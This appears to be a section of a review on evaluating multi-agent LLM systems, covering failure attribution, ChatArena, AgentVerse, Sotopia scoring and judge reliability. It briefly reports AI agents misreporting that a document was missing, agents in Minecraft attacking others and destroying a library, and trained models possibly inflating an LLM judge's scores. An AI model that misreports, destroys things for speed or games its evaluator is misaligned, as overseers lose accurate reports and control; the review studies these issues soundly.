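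Even with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agents often failed to contact others unless the task named the documents that the others held. One agent wrote in an antitrust report that an expert's report was "not provided", when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source.

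When agents have different owners, what counts as a failure depends on the owner, because a price that is bad for the buyer may be good for the seller. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore judge each agent against its own owner's interests, in addition to checking the final result and the log of what each agent did. The log matters for assigning blame because, without it, an outsider cannot tell whether an agent that denies having a document is mistaken or lying. But the two owners may be unwilling to share their logs, so it may be impossible to trace a failure from one owner's agent to the other's.

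### Communication failures in debates

A debate may fail without any one agent being clearly responsible, as when several agents talk each other out of the right answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer after more than one round. Open-weight models debated subjects such as medicine, finance and coding. The taxonomy has six broad categories, and one debate can have several labels. For five of the categories, the table compares the failed debates with a sample of 500 successful ones.

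| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from mistakes | 37% | 94% |

The last row is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The first two rows are more surprising, because they show that reasoning errors were as common in successful debates as in failed ones and that 91 percent of successful debates contained some kind of error. A program that attributes a failure to the first mistake it finds would therefore flag a mistake in most successful debates too.

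Pitre and colleagues also compared designs on the same questions. When agents could retrieve evidence, the failure rate on two sets of multi-hop questions fell from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

### How far people and models agree

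If experts disagree about the decisive step, a program cannot match all of them. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently marked, for each of 536 failures, the earliest step at which a correction was possible. All three chose the same step in 73.9 percent of cases, and at least two did in 95.9 percent. They agreed less about the type of failure, with a kappa of 0.62. A fourth annotator reviewed every case and made the final decision.

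Trained annotators often agree on the exact step, but in about a quarter of cases at least one chose a different step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such differences as legitimate, because annotators can disagree about how the task should have been done. Its benchmark keeps each annotator's judgement instead of requiring a single agreed answer.

Luan and colleagues also tested whether locating a fault helps repair it. Their software records every model reply and tool result, so it can replay an episode up to a chosen step, apply a correction there and let the agents continue live. Applying one such correction to each failed episode repaired 20.1 percent of the failures, while the best method that restarted the whole task repaired 6.9 percent in up to three attempts.

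This suggests that an approximate location is useful, but it does not prove that the chosen step caused the failure. The correction used evidence from the trace, whereas the methods that restarted the task were given at most the failed final output, so better advice may explain some of the difference. Four fifths of the failures also remained. Chance is also a problem, because a simple rerun reproduced the original failure only 68 percent of the time.

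Language models can disagree even about simpler diagnoses. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three judge models the same final responses, correct answers and definitions of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a response was right but not on why it was wrong. When one system replied that its tools could not find the answer, one judge called this an empty prediction and another called it a factual error. The categories may partly explain the disagreement, since such a reply does not fit neatly into either.

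A judge cannot detect some failures without the record of how the run ended. In one pattern that Ma and colleagues describe, one agent finds the correct answer but another keeps rejecting it until time runs out. A judge that sees the answer in the trace may count the run as a success. About three quarters of the failures in *MAESTRO* were silent, meaning the system produced a plausible but unusable answer without an error message.

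Human annotators also miss failures. In *MASIF* (2026), a study of less obvious failures, two annotators checked 45 traces that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already labelled. Between them, they found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five of these were found by both.

Sometimes no agent is at fault. A broken test or an incorrect file permission can make a good repair of the login page look like a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out such faults before blaming an agent, for example by running the same repair in a different environment. If the evidence still fits several causes, it recommends recording the case as unresolved.

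## ChatArena and AgentVerse: what they simulate and what they score

Diagnosing a failure requires a record of what the agents did, and researchers often use ready-made software to run agents together and produce that record. ChatArena and AgentVerse, both from 2023, are early examples. Both can simulate a classroom discussion, but neither has a standard measure of how well the discussion went. AgentVerse also includes a separate system for solving tasks, which its developers tested on existing sets of problems.

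### How ChatArena works

ChatArena is a Python library by Yuxiang Wu, Zhengyao Jiang and colleagues for running games and conversations between agents. Each agent has a role description and a backend, which produces its replies. The backend can be a commercial model, a model on the user's computer or a person typing. The environment holds the rules and the state of the game, and a program called the arena runs the turns.

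On each turn in ChatArena, a player receives a list of messages and replies in plain text, and the environment updates the state of the game. All messages go into a shared pool rather than directly to other players, and either the rules or the sender can determine who receives each one. To arrange the login team as a star, a user could write a rule that sends the tester's messages only to the planner.

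The pool can also hide messages temporarily. In rock-paper-scissors, each player should choose before seeing the other's move, even if the software prompts one of them first, so the pool withholds the current turn's messages.

Some of the built-in games, including chess and one version of tic-tac-toe, have fixed rules. In rock-paper-scissors and another version of tic-tac-toe, a language model acts as moderator, tracking the game and deciding when it ends. Using a model as moderator makes it easy to set up a new game by describing it in words, but a moderator that misreads the board could announce the wrong winner.

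The most elaborate game is Chameleon. All players learn a topic, and all but one, the chameleon, also learn a secret word. Each player gives a clue about the word, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. If they are right, the chameleon tries to guess the word. Suppose the topic is fruit and the word is "lemon". The clue "sour" might give the word away, while "tasty" might make the others suspect that the player doesn't know it.

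### What ChatArena records and scores

According to an older guide to ChatArena, a user can save a game's history to one file and its configuration to another. An evaluator could use the history to count messages or check who voted for whom, but would have to choose and write these measures.

The environment can also give each player a numerical reward on every turn, though this is optional. Anyone who builds a new environment for ChatArena has to write the functions that calculate rewards and determine when an episode ends. In chess, the reward can record who won. A classroom discussion has no winner, so the user would have to decide whether to reward correct answers, good questions or equal speaking time. In Chameleon, a reward for winning would leave out much of what happened. A chameleon that lost because it gave a bad clue would get the same reward as one that lost because it was unlucky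 in the vote.

Some later games have their own scoring. The Farama Foundation's *Releases* page describes changes to Umshini, a set of games that includes deception and content moderation. One release updated how the software judges these games, and another added labels for the type of weakness a successful attack exploited.

The Farama Foundation, which maintains reinforcement learning software, took over ChatArena in 2023. Its *Projects* page still lists ChatArena as "incubating", meaning that the foundation is working to bring it up to its standards. However, beam's tracker page, *Is Farama-Foundation/ChatArena still actively maintained?* (2026), dates the most recent code change to 11 August 2025 and classified the project as "dying" in July 2026, so users may have to update ChatArena themselves.

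### Simulation and task solving in AgentVerse

AgentVerse (OpenBMB, 2023) has one framework for simulation and another for task-solving. Its simulations include a classroom where a professor calls on students who raise their hands, a prisoner's dilemma, and a Pokémon world where the user can talk to the characters. In another, a code writer revises a program after feedback from a tester and a reviewer, much like the login team. The guide to these simulations explains how to start them but gives no scores, even for the programming team, whose code would be easy to test.

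The task-solving framework in *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) repeats four stages until the group reaches its goal or runs out of rounds.

In the recruitment stage, one agent reads the goal and writes descriptions of experts who could help. For the login bug, these might be a security engineer and a tester. Each description becomes the prompt for an agent. In the experiments, recruitment was only partly automatic because the researchers fixed the number of experts for each kind of task.

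The experts then decide together what to do. In a horizontal structure, every agent makes and refines a proposal, and a function f combines the proposals into a group decision A, for example by summarising them:

A = f(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

In a vertical structure, one agent, the solver, makes a proposal and the others review it. The solver revises the proposal until the reviewers agree or it reaches a limit, and the final version becomes the group's decision. With the login bug, the solver's first fix might reject only empty passwords, and a reviewer might point out that missing passwords still get through. Chen and colleagues used the vertical structure for maths, coding and writing, which require a single answer. They used the horizontal structure for tasks with several tools, where the agents had to divide the work.

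In the action stage, agents carry out the decision. An evaluator then compares the result with the goal and describes any shortcomings. If the result is not good enough, the recruiter receives this feedback and can change the group for the next round. In these experiments the evaluator was another agent, but it could also be a person.

The evaluator's judgement only determines whether the group continues, and is separate from the score that the paper reports. If the evaluator accepted a faulty login repair, AgentVerse would return it as the final answer, and someone would need a separate test to find the mistake.

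### The effect of having several agents

Chen and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in three settings. The plain prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step. The solo pipeline runs all four stages of AgentVerse with only one agent in the decision stage, and the group pipeline has two or four agents in that stage. The table shows the scores as percentages.

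| Task | GPT-3.5: plain | GPT-3.5: solo | GPT-3.5: group | GPT-4: plain | GPT-4: solo | GPT-4: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Writing with 20 given concepts | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| School maths (MGSM) | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Logic puzzles | – | – | – | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
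| Coding (HumanEval) | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

The comparison between solo and group isolates the effect of having several agents make the decision. Comparing the group with the plain prompt would also measure the effects of recruitment, feedback and, for coding with GPT-4, tests that an additional agent wrote. The solo pipeline still has a recruiter and an evaluator, so it is not strictly a single-agent baseline. The comparison also doesn't control for token use, since the group's reviewers use tokens too.

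On HumanEval, GPT-4 scored 5.5 percentage points higher with the group than with the plain prompt, but the solo pipeline alone gave 3.7 of those points. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the remaining 1.8 points represent three more solved problems, which could easily be chance. Even if the group solved everything the solo pipeline did and three more problems, chance alone would make all three differences favor the same setup a quarter of the time.

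In maths, the groups did slightly worse than the solo pipeline with both models. Chen and colleagues had already limited these groups to two agents because they noticed that additional reviewers made more false criticisms and led the solver to wrong answers. Larger groups would probably have done worse.

In AgentVerse, GPT-3.5's solo pipeline scored lower than the plain prompt in conversation, and GPT-4's group only equalled the plain prompt in maths. The paper's claim that both settings consistently beat the plain prompt is therefore not quite true.

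Chen and colleagues argue that the scores miss some advantages of groups. When asked for advice on building a hydrogen storage station in Ohio, a group of agents gave more specific suggestions than a single agent, such as checking whether the soil could support the tanks. A group also designed a calculator with a better interface than a single agent's. These advantages may be real, but two selected examples do not show how often they occur.

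### The ten tool tasks

The paper's largest difference between AgentVerse and a single agent is on ten tasks that each require at least two tools, such as a web browser and a program for running code. AgentVerse completed nine, while the single agent completed three. The single agent used ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools.

This test didn't include a single agent running the AgentVerse pipeline, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from having several agents. In six of its seven failures, the ReAct agent stopped before meeting all the requirements, a mistake AgentVerse's evaluator is designed to catch. For example, one task asked for the rules of a number game, a program to solve it and some similar games. The ReAct agent omitted the similar games. The AgentVerse group also omitted them in its first round, but the evaluator flagged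 this and the group added them in the next. A single agent with the same evaluator might also have added them.

The grading was also generous in places. The researchers wrote the tasks and marked the answers themselves. In one task, a user wanted a travel plan for Japan with a weather forecast. AgentVerse said it had gathered average weather data but did not include any, and the researchers still marked the forecast as complete. In another, it had to compare the prices of three cars but could not find the Tesla's. In a third, it failed to name the five bestselling books the user had asked for. AgentVerse failed only one task overall, so at least one of these last two incomplete answers must have counted as a success.

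### Helping, conforming and destroying a library

Chen and colleagues also had agents make paper, books and other items together in Minecraft, and describe three kinds of behaviour that they observed.

Volunteering includes offering time, materials or help. In one episode, an agent called Alice planned to collect sugar cane while Bob waited, but Bob suggested that they both collect it. In another, Alice and Bob finished their own work and offered to help Charlie gather leather. The agents had a common goal and each would fail if a partner failed, so these offers are evidence of coordination but only weak evidence of generosity.

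In the paper's example of conformity, Charlie began making items the group did not need, then went back to the task after Alice and Bob criticised this. Destructive behaviour includes attacking another agent or destroying a village library to get materials faster.

The paper describes selected episodes but does not turn them into social scores. To measure volunteering, for example, an evaluator could count how often an agent with spare time helped a partner who needed it. Without a count of such opportunities, a few examples of help do not show whether agents usually help. An evaluator would also have to decide whether a group that finishes its bookshelf should lose points if one agent attacks another.

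About 10 percent of the GPT-3.5 group's errors on MGSM, a maths benchmark, occurred when an agent with the right answer gave it up after wrong feedback from another agent. That is about five of the roughly 48 problems the group got wrong, out of 250. The group solved four fewer problems than the solo pipeline, so bad feedback could account for the whole difference. But to know whether feedback was harmful overall, we would also need to know how many wrong answers it corrected.

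Chen and colleagues did not see this problem with GPT-4. In Minecraft, Charlie benefited from giving in to criticism because the criticism was correct. A measure that only counted how often agents gave in would not distinguish Charlie's correction from the maths errors.

### Environments and benchmarks

An environment generates interactions, while a benchmark also fixes the tasks, partners and scoring so that researchers can compare results. ChatArena's Chameleon game is only an environment. An agent's result depends on its partners, so two laboratories that test the same model against different players could correctly report different win rates, and neither would be a general score for the model at Chameleon.

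To make a benchmark from the game, researchers would need to fix the secret words, the number of players and games, and the other players' models and prompts. They would also need a rule for scoring a chameleon that is caught but guesses the word. Keeping the same models can be difficult because companies withdraw old ones, so later researchers may be unable to repeat the test.

AgentVerse's simulations are environments in this sense, while its task-solving framework is a system that researchers can test on a benchmark. OpenBMB provides a command that runs this framework on HumanEval, a code benchmark that supplies the problems and the tests. Its scores don't measure how the agents treated one another while writing the code.

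An environment and a benchmark can share the same software. In the 2024 contest that Smith and colleagues ran, Concordia was the environment, and the organisers made it a benchmark by choosing the scenarios, background agents and scoring.

### What Concordia and Shachi standardise

Later toolkits make it easier to build and repeat simulations. Concordia, from Google DeepMind, borrows the game master from tabletop role-playing games. Agents describe their intended actions, and the game master determines what happens. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* describes the main changes in version 2.0, released in 2025. Users can now build agents and game masters from the same kinds of reusable components, or start with ready-made combinations. An engine organises the exchanges between agents and game masters, and checkpoints save the state of a simulation.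 A researcher could restart from a checkpoint with one agent's persona changed and compare what follows.

*Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separates agents from environments more strictly. Each agent has up to four parts: a language model, a configuration such as a persona, a memory and a set of tools. A standard interface connects the agent to the environment, and the environment also carries messages between agents, as in ChatArena. Researchers can therefore change an agent's memory without changing anything else, or move the same agent from a stock market to a social network.

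Shachi also distinguishes actions from tool calls. An action advances the simulation to the next step, while a tool call, such as a calculation, gives the agent information without advancing it. Two agents can therefore take the same number of steps even if one does more research before acting.

Kuroki and colleagues say that Concordia was not designed to provide this kind of structure or reproducible settings for social simulation. But they cite the 2023 version, and the engine and checkpoints in version 2.0 may address part of the criticism.

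Shachi uses standard parts but has no standard measure of social success, because each of the ten existing tasks it includes assesses the agents in its own way. Five tasks involve a single agent, and in three others agents affect each other only indirectly, for example through prices. Agents can talk to each other only in the remaining two, a simulated social network and Sotopia.

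## Sotopia: scoring social interaction on seven dimensions

In *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), pairs of agents play characters with private goals, and GPT-4 rates each agent on seven dimensions, such as how fully it achieved its goal and whether it kept its secrets. Researchers still use these ratings in late 2026 to compare models and to train them.

### One episode: selling a chair

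A Sotopia task consists of a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each character. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100 and another person is interested. Both agents know this, but each knows only its own goal. The buyer's goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90.

Each character has a name, an age, an occupation, a personality and a secret. The characters' relationship determines how much the agents know about each other. Strangers see nothing of each other's profiles, acquaintances see a few public details, and friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the secrets.

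The agents take turns. On each turn, an agent can speak, gesture, act physically, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, which is usually enough for people to finish the same tasks.

Suppose the buyer offers $70, the seller admits he was hoping for $90, and they settle on $84. An LLM judge then reads the episode and gives each agent a whole-number score on each dimension, with its reasons. The scores in this table are invented.

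| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its goal | 7 | 5 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 9 | 9 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important | 4 | 2 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept private facts and intentions to itself | 0 | −2 |
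| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or got worse | 1 | 1 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke social norms or laws | 0 | 0 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | | Plain average of the seven | 3.14 | 2.29 |

The judge's instructions do not specify how many goal points a price of $84 earns. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ten episodes in which a buyer with a target of about $14 opened below it but paid $14.50 to $16. These buyers scored about 8 out of 10 on average, so an agent can miss its target and still get a high score.

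### What goes into the overall score

The table shows the average scores that the judge gave the four models in the 2023 study.

| Dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | MPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 7.62 | 6.45 | 5.38 | 4.10 |
| Believability | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 | 6.17 |
| Knowledge | 3.73 | 3.40 | 3.11 | 2.11 |
| Secrets | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Relationship | 1.94 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
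| Social rules | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Overall | 3.31 | 2.93 | 2.52 | 1.87 |

GPT-4's overall score is

(7.62 + 9.28 + 3.73 − 0.14 + 1.94 − 0.07 + 0.81) / 7 = 23.17 / 7 = 3.31

The maximum overall score is 40/7, or about 5.71, so 3.31 is a better score than it would be on a scale that went up to 10.

Goal completion and believability account for 16.90 of GPT-4's 23.17 points, or 73 percent. This is partly because the scales cover different ranges. An agent that keeps every secret gets 0 for it, while one that stays perfectly in character gets 10. But each scale is ten points wide, so a one-point change on any dimension has the same effect on the overall score. If all seven scales ran from 0 to 10, every model's overall score would rise by 4.29 and the differences between models would stay the same.

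Those differences also come mostly from goal completion and believability, which account for 6.63 of the 10.09 points that separate GPT-4 from MPT-30B. Secrets and social rules contribute little because all four models averaged between −0.14 and −0.07 on both scales.

An average that close to zero can still include serious failures. GPT-4's −0.14 on secrets could mean that it revealed something minor (−1) in 14 percent of episodes or a critical secret (−10) in 1.4 percent. In one episode, an agent playing a prisoner revealed in its first message that she had covered up her brother's crime. Even a score of −10 for this would lower the episode's overall score by only 1.43 points. The worst secrets scores are therefore more useful than the overall average for judging whether an agent can handle confidential information.

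### The 2023 study and human players

GPT-4 generated the 40 characters and 90 scenarios, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Each scenario had five pairs of characters, which made 450 tasks, and the four models played them in every pairing. GPT-4 therefore generated the tasks, played in them and judged the results. Human raters, who scored a sample of episodes, still ranked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in the same order as the GPT-4 judge did.

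To compare GPT-4 with people, Zhou and colleagues chose 20 tasks that were especially hard for GPT-4. GPT-4 averaged 4.85 on goals when playing with humans. Its human partners averaged 5.95, and people who played with each other averaged 6.15. This choice of tasks favours the humans, so the gap may well have been smaller across all 450 tasks.

Some of the difference came from bargaining. With a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened at $454, so any further haggling pushed the price above its target. A human buyer opened at $400. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, partly because it kept repeating what the other side had said before answering.

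The human advantage is small in the overall score, which is 2.59 for GPT-4, 2.68 for its human partners and 2.72 for people who played with each other. Humans lead by more than a point on goals, but because the overall score averages seven dimensions, that lead adds less than 0.2 to it. Slightly lower human scores on some other dimensions reduce the gap further.

### How much the partner matters

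In one episode, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Llama 2 kept ignoring GPT-4's questions, even after GPT-4 pointed this out, and both agents failed. Zhou and colleagues found more generally that weak partners could lower other models' scores. The averages in the table above therefore depend on which four models took part.

The choice of partner can even change which model scores higher. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models both in self-play and with GPT-4o as the partner. The table shows the goal scores GPT-4o assigned as the judge.

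| Model | All tasks, self-play | All tasks, with GPT-4o | Hard tasks, self-play | Hard tasks, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.29 | 8.42 | 6.33 | 6.64 |
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 8.19 | 6.97 | 6.97 |
| OpenAI o1 | 7.93 | 8.09 | 5.69 | 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.91 | 6.71 | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.85 | 8.12 | 5.67 | 6.70 |

In self-play, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scores slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro across all tasks and clearly higher on the hard ones. When GPT-4o is the partner, Gemini leads by 1.41 points across all tasks and 0.80 on the hard ones.

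Self-play is a particularly poor test of bargaining. When a model bargains with itself over the chair, it gains as the buyer what it loses as the seller. A model that gives in easily can therefore do as well on average as one that bargains hard, and may do better if the tougher model often fails to reach a deal with itself.

### How well the judge matched human raters

Zhou and colleagues had people rate about 200 episodes on the same seven dimensions, with two raters per episode. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

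| Dimension | When models played | When humans played |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secrets | 0.22 | – |

With a correlation of 0.71, the judge's scores account for about half of the variation in human scores (0.71² ≈ 0.50). For secrets, they account for about 5 percent. When humans played the characters, the correlation was lower on four of the six dimensions with a result, so the judge is less suitable for scoring conversations that involve people. The comparison between GPT-4 and humans on goals is more reliable, because the judge's scores correlated most strongly with human scores on goal completion, whether models or humans played the characters.

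Part of the problem with secrets is that most agents score 0 or close to it, so the correlation depends on a small number of leaks. The judge was also too lenient on secrets and social rules, where its scores were often well above the range that human raters gave. Explaining each part of a scale in more detail did not improve the judge's agreement with people.

Believability contributes more points to the overall score than any other dimension, but the judge's believability scores had a correlation of only 0.45 with human scores. The judge gave Llama 2 an average of 8.10 for believability, while human raters gave it 4.28 on a smaller sample. The human raters did not agree closely with each other either, with a kappa of 0.20 on believability and 0.38 on goal completion, so some of the judge's apparent error comes from noise in the human scores.

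This validation covers GPT-4 as a judge of models from 2023. Wang, Li and colleagues cite earlier validation to justify using GPT-4o to judge newer models, but a different judge or different players could produce different errors. Later sections discuss the reliability of LLM judges in general.

### Training on the judge's scores

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the judge's scores stay reliable when a model is trained on them. They used GPT-4 to generate new social tasks. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small model, to imitate GPT-4's conversations that had received high goal scores, and afterward trained it on its own highly rated conversations.

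On hard tasks, human raters gave the small trained model 4.29 for goal completion and GPT-4 5.25. The judge gave them 5.71 and 5.89, which made the two seem nearly equal. It overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and GPT-4 by 0.64, and the gap between its scores and human scores widened as training went on. Selecting conversations by the judge's score favours those it overrates as well as good ones, so a model trained on them can learn what inflates the score as well as what makes a conversation good.

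Training still improved the model. Human raters scored it 2.05 points higher than the original Mistral-7B on believability, 1.91 higher on relationships and 1.11 higher on social rules. The judge was therefore useful for training, but its scores were no longer a fair way to compare the trained model with GPT-4.

The same concern applies to a 2025 result from Wang, Li and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards from a language model that estimated how much each reply advanced the agent's goal. The trained model scored 8.06 on hard tasks in self-play, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o. Human annotators preferred it to models trained by other methods and found no sign that it was exploiting the judge. But the annotators did not compare it with GPT-4o, so the only evidence for that lead comes from an LLM judge.

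### Scores of models from 2026

In November 2026, Chen, Lin and colleagues reported goal scores on hard tasks of 8.19 for Qwen3.8-Flash and 8.09 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. In an ordinary conversation, these models reason before each reply but lose that reasoning before the next turn. When the researchers presented the conversation as a series of tool calls, with each of the partner's replies as the result of a call, the models kept their earlier reasoning. Goal scores rose to 8.66 for Qwen and 8.41 for DeepSeek. These gains are larger than the variation between three repeats of the test (standard deviations of at most 0.13). Overall scores rose less, from 3.70 to 3.91 for Qwen and from 3.67 to 3.80 for DeepSeek.

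The 8.66 is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 4.85 from 2023, which comes from 20 tasks with human partners. Later studies use a different hard set, which *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) reports as 70 of the 450 tasks. When GPT-4o was the partner, that study also ran each task twice to balance which agent spoke first, since speaking order can also affect scores.

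Scores also depend on which model judges the conversation. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) had three models score the same conversations. For its best method on the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave an average goal score of 4.37, GLM-5.2 gave 4.31 and Kimi K2.6 gave 3.17. All three judges ranked this method first on goals, but they disagreed about the order of the others. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies, especially for small differences.

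Goal scores can also rise at the expense of other dimensions. In *SocialRL* (2026), a trained version of Qwen3-8B played hard tasks against GPT-5.5 and scored 5.94 on goals and 0.26 on relationships, while a baseline scored 5.11 and 2.30. The trained model ranks higher on goals, but these two differences alone would put it 0.17 lower on the plain average of the seven dimensions. Which ranking is more useful depends on the situation, since a buyer who will never see the seller again may care only about the price. The trained model's goal score also depended on the opponent, and its average over all opponents was 7.07.

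One alternative is to use human judges throughout. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 17,676 human votes on 15 models, with at least three trained annotators for each comparison. But each model wrote only one reply to a prepared conversation, so the annotators could not see how a partner would have reacted or whether the character would have achieved its goal.

### Checking what the agents agreed

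An evaluator can also check the agreement that the agents reach. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts situations from Sotopia so that a program can verify their outcomes. In one situation, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. In the first version, she can attend and wants him only to review a slide. In the second, she cannot attend, so Leo has to present. Only Maya knows which version is true, and an agent playing Leo that always makes the same offer will fail one of them.

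After the conversation, each agent separately records its own version of the agreed plan. A program checks whether the plan is feasible, which requires the two records to match and satisfy both agents' private conditions. An LLM judge then checks that the conversation supports the plan and contains no faults such as invented authority or endless repetition. The table compares the success rates with Sotopia's goal score for five of the 13 models, each partnered with Qwen3-8B.

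| Model | Goal score | Feasible plan | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 87.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 73.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 62.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 49.6% | 20.4% |

Twelve of the 13 models had goal scores between 9.12 and 9.75, so the score hardly distinguishes them. Their success rates on both checks ranged from 50 to 83 percent. Across all 13 models, 36 percent of conversations with a goal score of 8 or more failed at least one check.

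Some of these failures are not errors by the goal-score judge. The tested agent may sometimes have done well while Qwen3-8B recorded the wrong plan, and the second check covers faults that the goal score was not meant to measure. But GPT-5.6 Luna's conversations failed to produce a feasible plan in 26 percent of tasks, which is hard to see from an average goal score of 9.61.

### Longer histories

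An ordinary Sotopia episode is one short conversation. A seller who lies about a chair's condition never meets the buyer again, so any lasting damage affects the evaluation only if the judge predicts it when scoring the relationship.

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) had the same two characters meet in 40 consecutive episodes and remember the earlier ones. It scored only goal completion and believability. One character might ask the other to donate to a charity, then ask again for a different charity in a later episode, when the other may be less willing to give.

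When agents received the full text of all their past conversations, both scores fell over successive episodes. GPT-4o declined most, followed by Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 on goals, while human players kept scoring well. The agents sometimes mixed up the current goal with an old one or confused themselves with the other character. When Goel and Zhu replaced each past conversation with a summary of 200 to 300 words, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 stayed near the maximum throughout.

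But most of these episodes required no knowledge of earlier ones, so an agent could succeed by treating each as new. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five scenarios that did depend on earlier meetings. The models' goal scores dropped sharply in these scenarios, even with the summaries, but humans' scores did not. Five scenarios is a small sample, and newer models may do better than the ones tested, which date from 2024.

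Long histories also caused trouble for the judge. GPT-4 overrated believability late in the series, so Goel and Zhu gave it a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating sentences or failing to leave once both goals were settled. Each fault costs 5 points:

believability = max(initial score − 5 × number of faults, 0)

Two faults reduce even a perfect 10 to 0, so the size of the decline in believability partly reflects this severe penalty. The judge also missed some faults. A human annotator reviewed 50 episodes in which the judge had found that an agent did not repeat its private goal word for word, and found that the agent did repeat it in 17 of them.

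### More than two agents

All the scores so far come from pairs. *SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) extended the software to larger groups, which can use a group chat and private messages. Agents speak either in a fixed order or whenever they choose. In a stress test, one computer ran 150 agents at once.

In one example, five agents plan what to do together. Alex wants to work on a project, Taylor wants to go camping and the other three have no preference. The three gradually side with Alex, and Taylor then agrees to put the project first and go camping later. A single example cannot show how often a minority gives in, and this one does not show whether Taylor was persuaded or merely outnumbered.

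Users can also define their own measures. In a simulated job negotiation, a candidate and a hiring manager divide 8,400 points according to the salary and start date they agree on. Agreeable candidates reached a deal in 95 percent of negotiations and averaged 5,228 points. Disagreeable candidates never reached a deal but averaged 4,180 points, so it is unclear what the points represent when there is no deal.

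### Separate scores for each agent

SOTOPIA-S4 still uses the original seven measures by default, and these rate each agent separately. In a group of five, they could show that one agent did not achieve its goal, but an evaluator would have to add a measure of how far the group's opinions had converged.

Even with two agents, scoring each one separately doesn't measure how they divided the gains. If the chair sells for $80, the judge might give the buyer 10 for its goal and the seller 4. If it sells for $85, both might get 7. The average is 7 in both cases. An equality index could distinguish the two sales, but goal scores may be a poor basis for one because a point for the buyer may not be worth as much money as a point for the seller.

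## Measuring fairness between agents and towards the people they affect

One measure of fairness is how evenly agents share their gains, as when a buyer and a seller settle on a price. Another is whether agents treat each other or the people they serve differently because of who they are, for instance by conceding more readily to a man than to a woman. Agents can pass both tests and still gain at the expense of outsiders, as when two sellers evenly split the profit from an inflated price.

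### Four measures of how evenly gains fall

Let x₁ to xₙ be the payoffs of n agents and T their total. The Gini coefficient adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2nT)

It is 0 if everyone gets the same and (n − 1)/n if one agent gets everything. Jain's index, which comes from research on sharing network capacity, runs the other way, from 1 for equal payoffs down to 1/n:

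J = T² / (n Σᵢ xᵢ²)

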